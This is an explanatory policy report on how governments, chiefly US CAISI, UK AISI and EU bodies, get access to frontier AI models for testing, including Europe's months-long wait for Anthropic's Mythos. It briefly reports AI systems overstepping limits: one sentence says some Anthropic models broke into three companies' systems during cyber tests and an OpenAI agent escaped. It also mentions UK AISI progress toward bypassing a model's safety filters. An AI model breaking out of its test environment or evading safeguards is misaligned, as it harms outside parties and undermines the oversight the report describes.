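# Regulators' access to frontier AI models: why European authorities may be shut out of models tested by the US government

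## What it means for a government to have access to an AI model

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, tested Claude Mythos Preview. The American company Anthropic had released this model, which has strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. No authority in the European Union reported having tested it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, but it had not been able to test the model.

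Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Governments want to examine such models because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can be used to repair them or to attack the hospital, and because a developer that evaluates its own product has an interest in the result. "Access" can mean a login, a specially prepared copy of the model or a right to read the company's files, and an agency may have any of these without the others.

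### Why the developer decides

A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training, and some software to run them. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power, including a regulator, can download the model, query it without limit, alter it and examine its internals without asking permission. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one that outsiders can reach only through an API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers) or by similar means. Outsiders therefore test these models through an account that the developer can refuse, slow down or close.

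The developer also chooses which version of the model an agency can use. The public version is trained to decline dangerous requests, and separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests and can block or divert them before the model responds. An agency with an ordinary account therefore tests the model and these safeguards together.

### The levels of access

Anyone can read the system cards a developer publishes, which describe a model's tests and known risks, and in some cases its periodic risk reports. An agency can learn from these what the developer says it measured and check the claims against one another, but it cannot check what the developer left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic removed the whole account of an incident from one public risk report, and that its own model Claude had judged the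 incident among the most informative about alignment (how far a model's conduct matches its developer's intentions).

An agency with access to the public interface can ask the model its own questions. Evaluators call this black-box access because they see only the inputs and outputs. It works well for testing the product as sold, such as whether the model answers a plain request for attack code, but poorly for measuring the model's full ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards on the commercial version can hide that ability, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few runs for a statistically meaningful result.

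A reduced-safeguard version removes much of that obstacle. The developer switches off the filters around the model or supplies a "helpful-only" copy that was never trained to refuse. Such access is now fairly common for government testers in the two countries that have it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers "frequently" give these versions to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both an interface with the filters off and a helpful-only version among the forms of access OpenAI granted to outside testers of GPT-5, who included CAISI and UK AISI.

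Even then, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, as UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show. In 3 of 10 attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours, which shows that it is capable of doing so. It failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does not conclude that the model is bad at such attacks, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. Performance was also still rising when the computing budget ran out. And because the simulated networks had no active defenders, the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one. Better test environments might solve that last problem, but deeper access to the model would not.

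Access can also include the model's reasoning and internal state. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces on the way to an answer, and developers often withhold the raw version from customers. It helps an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is declining or holding back. Internal state means the numbers passing through the network as it works. Charnock and colleagues call partial access to it grey-box and full access white-box. White-box access includes the ability to retrain the model in ways the evaluator chooses. There is some evidence that examining internal state reveals problems that questioning misses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias in models' predictions in cases where input-output tests had shown little. But internal evidence is easy to misread. In *White Box Evidence Packages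 for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), a language model that wrote audit reports cited internal evidence more when it had some, but its reports became less well grounded. Human specialists may do better than this automated auditor, but they would also have to validate their findings.

An agency that held a model's weights could run the model on its own computers, repeat a test later on the identical version and keep its queries private from the developer. It would also have to protect the weights from criminals and foreign intelligence services that want them. It could not learn how the product behaves from the weights alone, because the filters and tools around the model are separate. The agency may be able to get most of the scientific benefit without holding the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators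 indirectly run whatever procedures they like on a model without copying its weights.

Some questions have to be answered from the developer's records or by its staff, such as what went into the training data, which internal tests gave awkward results, and how the company uses the model in its own work. Two reviews of the same Anthropic risk report, both by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, show how much access at this level can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version and extensive other non-public data, and kept a right to redact. In the second review,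 METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Questioning the models could hardly have settled whether they had, because that depends on what was happening inside the company.

### An invented example: 100 hacking tasks

Access to a reduced-safeguard version, rather than just the public interface, matters a great deal for testing hacking ability. Suppose an agency gives the public version of a model 100 hacking tasks. The filters block 70, and the model solves 18 of the other 30. The agency records a score of 18 out of 100, although the model attempted only 30 tasks.

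That figure is a poor measure of the model's ability. The model solved 18 tasks and failed 12, and the remaining 70 are blank, so its true score could be anything from 18 to 88. Scaling up from the tasks it attempted (18 of 30, or 60 per cent) is also unreliable, because filters block the requests that look most dangerous rather than a random selection.

Now the developer provides a version with reduced safeguards. It attempts all 100 tasks and solves 53: the same 18 as before, plus 35 that the filters had blocked. So 53 is roughly how many an attacker who got around the filters could solve, and the safeguards hold back 35 of those, about two-thirds, from a user who doesn't try to evade them. The agency needs both runs to calculate that share. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues for publishing both kinds of result, because a test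 without safeguards approximates the worst an adversary could do, and only comparing the two results shows what the safeguards add.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built from vulnerable software. For each task, the models were asked for an analysis of the flaw, a proof of concept that triggers it, and a working exploit. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept and every exploit, including 157 proofs of concept that security experts had rated as lower-risk. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for the closed models, 5,586 came from the providers' filters, which ended the exchange or passed it to another model, rather than from the models themselves. Those five models therefore scored zero on the risky tasks, while three open-weight models, which rarely refused, solved between 59 and 64 per cent of them.

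The zeros are not evidence that the five models are weak. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, succeeded on 78 per cent of the harmless requests that its filters let through. For two other closed models, Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which the exchange ended in a refusal although a working proof of concept or exploit was already in the model's workspace. They tested the public versions, so the study cannot show how the five models would score with their filters off.

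Anthropic has published a nearly full comparison of one model with and without its filters. It said at the launch that Claude Fable 5, released for general use in June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, are the same underlying model. Fable 5, with its filters on, made no progress on the company's hacking tests. Mythos 5, with those filters lifted, had what Anthropic called "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Anthropic did not try to get past the filters in its tests of Fable 5, but it reported that UK AISI had made progress towards a general method of doing so in a brief testing window. An authority that could test only Fable 5, using ordinary prompts, would have seen a model that appeared unable to hack.

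### Using a model, evaluating it and ordering it open

Government access to a model varies in what the agency may do with it, as well as in how deep it goes. User access lets an agency use a model for its own work, such as finding flaws in its own software, but gives it no right to judge the model or its developer. Evaluation access lets an outside body measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Compelled access is evaluation access that an authority can order by law, with a penalty for refusal.

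News reports tend to conflate different kinds of access. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA was to gain access as a user by joining Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic lets partners use Mythos to secure critical software. A Glasswing partner may well use a more capable version than the public can buy, but still have no mandate to report on whether the model is safe. Access also varies within the US government. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency was using Mythos in April 2026 and CAISI was reportedly testing it, while Anthropic had briefed CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, but not given it access.

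When an evaluator depends on a company's consent, the need to stay on good terms can affect what it reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and substantial non-public information. Each company could silently withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A government institute that tests by agreement has similar reasons to be tactful.

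### Before release or after

If an evaluator finds a hole in a model's safeguards before launch, the developer can close it before anyone exploits it. A hole found after launch may still be fixed, but users have had the model in the meantime. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, a late review can uncover problems in a later Mythos model, but UK AISI misses the period when the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. Earlier testing had included that period. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what government testers found.

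How long evaluators have access also matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that UK AISI and another evaluator had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the longest continuous access to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A developer may also keep changing a model after early testing and release something different from what the evaluators saw, which is a reason to test again after release, as CAISI's agreements allow.

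A restricted release makes it harder to classify a model as released or unreleased. By mid-April 2026, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations without putting it on general sale, so they were using a model that was still unreleased for everyone else.

### Which public bodies can compel access

Among the bodies involved in the 2026 cases, only the European Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model. Its AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. *Article 92* of the Act provides for access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, with fines for refusal. These enforcement powers only took effect in August 2026. The Commission did not yet have them in the spring, when Mythos Preview was the issue, and a spokesperson told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association,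 that it would use them to obtain access "if needed".

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand access to a model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, does not enforce the Act and has no such power under it. Neither do national cyber agencies such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which has to protect German networks from the threats these models make possible.

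UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no power to compel access to models. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, all by agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, also tests under agreements with developers. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with both institutes as voluntary.

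## How the US government came to test models first

The US government's early access to new models began with voluntary agreements with two companies. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart, now UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements to the developers. The announcement included no role for any EU body.

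### From safety institute to CAISI

In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring in expertise from the rest of the government. A standards institute needs such help to judge, for example, whether a model can provide useful information about nuclear weapons. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, included the National Security Agency (NSA), ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

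The Trump administration kept the testing but changed the institute's purpose. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would keep voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The agency whose test results European regulators would most like to see is therefore also supposed to resist foreign rules that Washington considers excessive.

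On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identifies as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not specify what had changed.

The agreements cover tests before and after release, often on versions with reduced safeguards, and let evaluators from other agencies take part through TRAINS. They also support testing in classified settings. This widened CAISI's role, since Lutnick's statement a year earlier had given it only "unclassified evaluations" to lead. Classified testing probably also makes sharing harder, because an agency cannot freely send classified results to regulators in Brussels.

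CAISI was politically weaker than its list of partners suggests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. The centre has since changed its name again, and NIST's website now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

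### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI testing at a ceremony on 21 May. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness. Trump signed a revised version privately on 2 June. It allows a review window of up to 30 days, down from the 90 proposed in the original draft.

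The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of setting up the tests and requires them to consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". CISA may struggle to do its share of the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

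The tests cover only hacking. The order calls for a classified process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model is covered. It calls for no similar process or threshold for biological or chemical weapons, which remain part of CAISI's remit.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as a period before public release, but it starts earlier. In a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview, the government's access period would come before the first partner received the model. If the developer used the full 30 days, a foreign institute on the partner list would start a month after the American agencies.

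A high score in the tests has very little legal effect. It makes the model a covered frontier model, which brings it into the voluntary scheme for early access. Even if the NSA found that a new model could break into well-defended networks, the order would not empower any agency to delay the release, impose conditions on it or fine the developer. The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. The agencies may share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", but the developer may still release the model.

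In practice a developer might hesitate to ignore a bad result, because the government has other powers. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for a time, then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned. It did not need the testing order to do this. Companies presumably also have this in mind when they decide whether to take part in testing.

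Developers were cooperating with the government before the framework existed. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### A framework that only participants can read

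The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official said that they had met the deadline, but did not say which metrics the tests would use or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported a similar escape by one of its agents.

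On 4 August White House staff presented the framework to companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to Forlini's sources. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the White House did not plan to publish the document and that only participating companies would see the details. The White House still had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

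The test tasks should stay secret for good reason, since a developer could train a model on published tasks and some of them might help attackers. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. Companies that are not involved cannot find out how a model enters the process or what the government does with a worrying result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

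The secrecy is a particular problem for foreign authorities. Even if an American developer told the European Commission that its model had been through the US tests, the Commission could not look up what the tests measured or how high the threshold was. The order also places confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access. These protect trade secrets but, depending on their wording, could stop an American agency from sharing its findings. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and the UK did not respond.

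### Who receives new models

The order invites developers to work with the government on choosing the trusted partners that get early access. Its stated purposes are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate passage on helping defenders get AI tools lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The order does not mention foreign governments.

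The White House had taken an interest in these lists before the order. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos Preview. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the White House opposed the plan on national security grounds and because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the existing users and the government.

On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and adds that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The companies had previously drawn up these lists themselves. The approvals reportedly ran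 through a government programme called Gold Eagle.

The White House describes participation as "voluntary". That may be accurate, but a company that was free to stay out could still have to accept the government's choices once it joined. The evidence for outright control is thin because it comes from two unnamed people, though it is consistent with the objection to the 70 organisations and with an order that asks for joint selection. The White House seems to have real influence over the lists, but it is less certain that it can veto any name.

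Even if the US government only influences who gets access to a restricted model, that changes a European agency's position. Agencies usually get user access through a place on a partner list. In April, an agency that wanted a place had to persuade Anthropic. Since the summer, it may also have to persuade the US government, under unpublished criteria.

### What CAISI publishes

Foreign authorities could make do with less access if they could read the American results, but they might lose those too. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The Journal's sources were unnamed, and this account of its story comes from a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd (2026)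 responded to the report by writing to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

If there was a complete halt, it was brief. On 17 July NIST (2026) released a summary of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed on 23 July, and a report on GLM-5.3 came later.

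Reports on American models have not resumed in the same way. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI updates showed several assessments of Chinese models since June, along with guidance on testing methods, but no separate report on an American model. The list also included an older joint pre-deployment evaluation with the British institute, from when both bodies still had "Safety" in their names. In all, it contained only a small number of model evaluations, although CAISI had finished more than 40 by May. The June instruction cannot fully explain that gap, because most of those evaluations were already unpublished when the officials reportedly gave it.

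Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered censorship as well as performance and security. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan calls for them. His complaint is correct at least for GLM-5.2, since the report on that model has chapters on capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards but nothing on propaganda or censorship.

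The public can still see some results for American models in the comparison columns of these reports. For example, CAISI's measurements of Mythos Preview are in an appendix to its report on GLM-5.2.

### Testing Chinese models without asking

CAISI did not need an agreement with Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, because the company had published the model's weights. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the set-up in detail. To make sure that it was running the model properly, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests. It then compared GLM-5.2 with other models on nine capability benchmarks. Five of these appear here, with results for GLM-5.2 and three American models.

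| Benchmark (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
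| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The four models differ much more on the hacking and programming tests than on the science and mathematics tests, where all of them score close to full marks. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and gives credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview earned more than two and a half times as much credit as GLM-5.2.

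To turn many scores into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, which for overall capability came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, a 400-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger will solve it about 91 per cent of the time.

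By this measure, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking, on which GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating any bad intent. These tests covered only what a user can get by asking, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing altogether.

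Such tests are a useful check on a developer's own claims. According to DeepSeek's published results, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the same model on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them not public, and found it was about eight months behind the American models.

Kimi K3 was a harder case because CAISI and UK AISI tested it before its weights were out. Its developer, Moonshot, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited the institutes to a selection of hacking tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They could still run the 32-step simulated network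 attack that UK AISI had used for Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Developers of closed American models do not release the weights. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models through cloud interfaces, using versions with the filters around the model switched off. The refusals trained into the models were still active, so even these scores may be somewhat too low. A European agency with enough processors and skilled staff could now repeat the GLM-5.2 tests in the table, using the same file that CAISI downloaded. It could buy accounts for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but only for the public versions with their filters on, and it could not buy an account for Mythos Preview.

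## Anthropic's Mythos and Europe's five-month wait

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave the model to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised up to $100 million in free use, so cost was unlikely to prevent any of the chosen organisations from using the model.

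Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls, for 27 years. Anthropic said it could not release such a model widely until it had better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It wrote that governments "across the world" had an essential role in this work, but it reported talking only to American officials and described no way for a foreign government to get the model.

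### What Britain measured while the EU waited

UK AISI published its test results the following Monday. Some tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

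A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April, and completed the industrial-control simulation in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the improvement on the network attack could be partly luck, but no model had completed the industrial-control simulation before. An agency that had tested the model only in April would have had outdated information about its capabilities by mid-May.

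EU authorities had no first-hand knowledge of the model even as it stood in April. Germany's BSI, the only one of the eight agencies to confirm talks with Anthropic, had learned something about how the model worked but had not run it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed. According to The Decoder, Politico got no answer when it asked whether those talks covered Mythos. The eight agencies are only a sample, and some of the others may have been talking to Anthropic without confirming it.

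It is hard to say how much this harmed European security. European networks run much of the same software as American ones, so they benefit when a Glasswing partner finds a flaw and the vendor repairs it. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already repairing their systems successfully with less sophisticated models. He expected some painful years but no "doomsday".

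Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, is more pessimistic in CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*. She argues that European institutions cannot help operators close a gap if they do not know which flaws the models are finding, and that AI could cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack to days or hours. Both she and De Vries could be right, since he is concerned with whether defenders have usable tools and she with who gets the warning first. A bank in Frankfurt could manage well with a public model and still hear about a serious flaw later than a bank in New York.

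### Parliament complains and Anthropic makes an offer

In early May Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, citing short notice. At a hearing on 6 May the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told the Parliament's internal market committee that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access to the model. She also referred to "our analysis of the model", which presumably relied on published results and on what Anthropic had told her staff.

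That month, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, asking that ENISA get access. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, they warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools.

Anthropic later appeared before the committee, but it did not send Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, whom the committee had asked for. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* quotes the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak as saying, "It's clear from this hearing Anthropic doesn't care about Europe." She also asked what the company was doing to keep people safe in Europe as well as the United States, and to make sure that nobody would use the model "for geopolitical gain". The choice of witness is weak evidence of how Anthropic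 regarded Europe. Her question is harder to dismiss, because an American company had decided which defenders would get the model first and had initially named only American ones.

OpenAI took advantage of the opening by offering the Commission access to a new model with strong hacking abilities. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, made the offer in a letter and said the company had begun contacting member states as well. On 11 May the Commission welcomed the offer and said it would like something similar from Anthropic. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, could not yet say whether the model would go to ENISA, the AI Office or DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department.

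At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) gives 28 May as the planned date of the meetings, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* puts the meeting on 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cites unnamed people as saying that ENISA would be the first EU body with access to the model.

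On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers to industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name ENISA. Australia was among the countries. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that the country's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, welcomed the Australian government's inclusion.

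### Three months of talks on secure access

The offer did not itself give ENISA access to the model. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández reports that an ENISA source said access had "not yet been confirmed", and that another person close to the talks said the EU first had to set up a framework for using the model securely. Every new Glasswing member likewise had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start.

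The EU had its own security concern. According to Heise, the Financial Times reported that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. The model runs on computers that the agency does not control, so to check software for flaws, the agency has to send the code to those computers and receive the list of flaws back from them.

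Anthropic's current terms for vetted security users suggest why this was difficult to settle. Its Cyber Verification Program requires most participants to let the company retain their data to watch for misuse. These terms date from October, and those under discussion in June may have been different, but the two sides' interests would have conflicted in much the same way. A developer that gives others access to a dangerous tool wants to see how they use it, while a cybersecurity agency does not want a foreign company to hold a record of its weaknesses.

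The US government then interrupted the talks with its export order of 12 June, three days after the launch of Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 was initially available again only to approved US organisations. The order accounts for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer to ENISA and the start of the agency's access. The limit to US organisations may account for many more, and negotiations over terms for the rest, but nobody involved has published a breakdown.

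### What ENISA received and what the AI Office did not

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months after the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. News reports differ on the length of the delay because they count from different events. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from the release of Mythos 5.

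By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the Commission's spokesperson said ENISA did not have. An unnamed insider said that UK AISI did not have it either. Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing.

ENISA seems to have user access to Mythos and to be using it to examine the model as well. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the arrangement as a chance for European officials to examine Mythos independently, and ENISA can try the model on its own tasks. But no published term gives ENISA a version with reduced safeguards, access to the model's internal state or a right to publish its findings.

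Anthropic gave ENISA the model by agreement, so it is misleading for The Next Web to call the case one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. The Commission's powers to compel access had been in force for 39 days when Anthropic provided the model, and the prospect of an order may have encouraged it to agree. The Commission has not said whether it did.

The AI Office is not known to have received any version of Mythos. In May Sioli said that it had none. In September Regnier named only ENISA as the recipient, according to the agency report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and the other accounts of the announcement. The AI Office may still learn something from ENISA's tests, because ENISA supports the Commission department that the office belongs to, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members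 of European Commission's AI Office*. Whether ENISA may pass on detailed results would depend on its terms with Anthropic, which are not public.

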